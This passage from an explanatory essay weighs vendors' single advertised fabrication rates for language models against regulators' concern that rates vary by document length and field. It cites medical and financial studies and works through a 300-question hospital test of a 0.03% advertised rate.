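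Vendors have a reasonable case for publishing a single rate. A small hospital can't label 10,000 questions, but a vendor can test its model once and spread the cost over all its customers. If every hospital ran its own test, the results wouldn't be comparable. Burchard and Halperin could also argue that finding a fact in a document is a general skill, which a model trained on varied documents should be able to apply to new ones.

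A model's fabrication rate can vary greatly from one use to another, which is a problem for regulators. GLM 4.6's lowest fabrication rate in Roig's study was about 7% with short documents and 70% with long ones. A single average would hide this difference between a hospital with short discharge letters and a law firm with long case files. The harm also varies, since a fabricated drug allergy is usually worse than a fabricated meeting date.

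Results from medicine and finance mostly support the regulators. In Jha and colleagues' medical tests, one model still answered more than half of the questions when rewarded for abstaining, while another given the same reward answered none. Exam questions are a poor substitute for patients' records, and the models that Omar and colleagues tested often accepted invented details in patient cases even when told to be cautious. In finance, Pawar and colleagues found in tests at BNY that a safeguard can work fairly well on one task and fail on another.

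A general fabrication rate is still useful for deciding which products to try, and even a small test can show a customer that the rate doesn't hold for its own files. Suppose a model has an advertised rate of 0.03%, and a hospital asks it 300 unanswerable questions about the hospital's records. If the advertised rate applied there, the chance of seeing two or more fabricated answers would be about 0.4%, so seeing two would be strong evidence that the rate doesn't apply.
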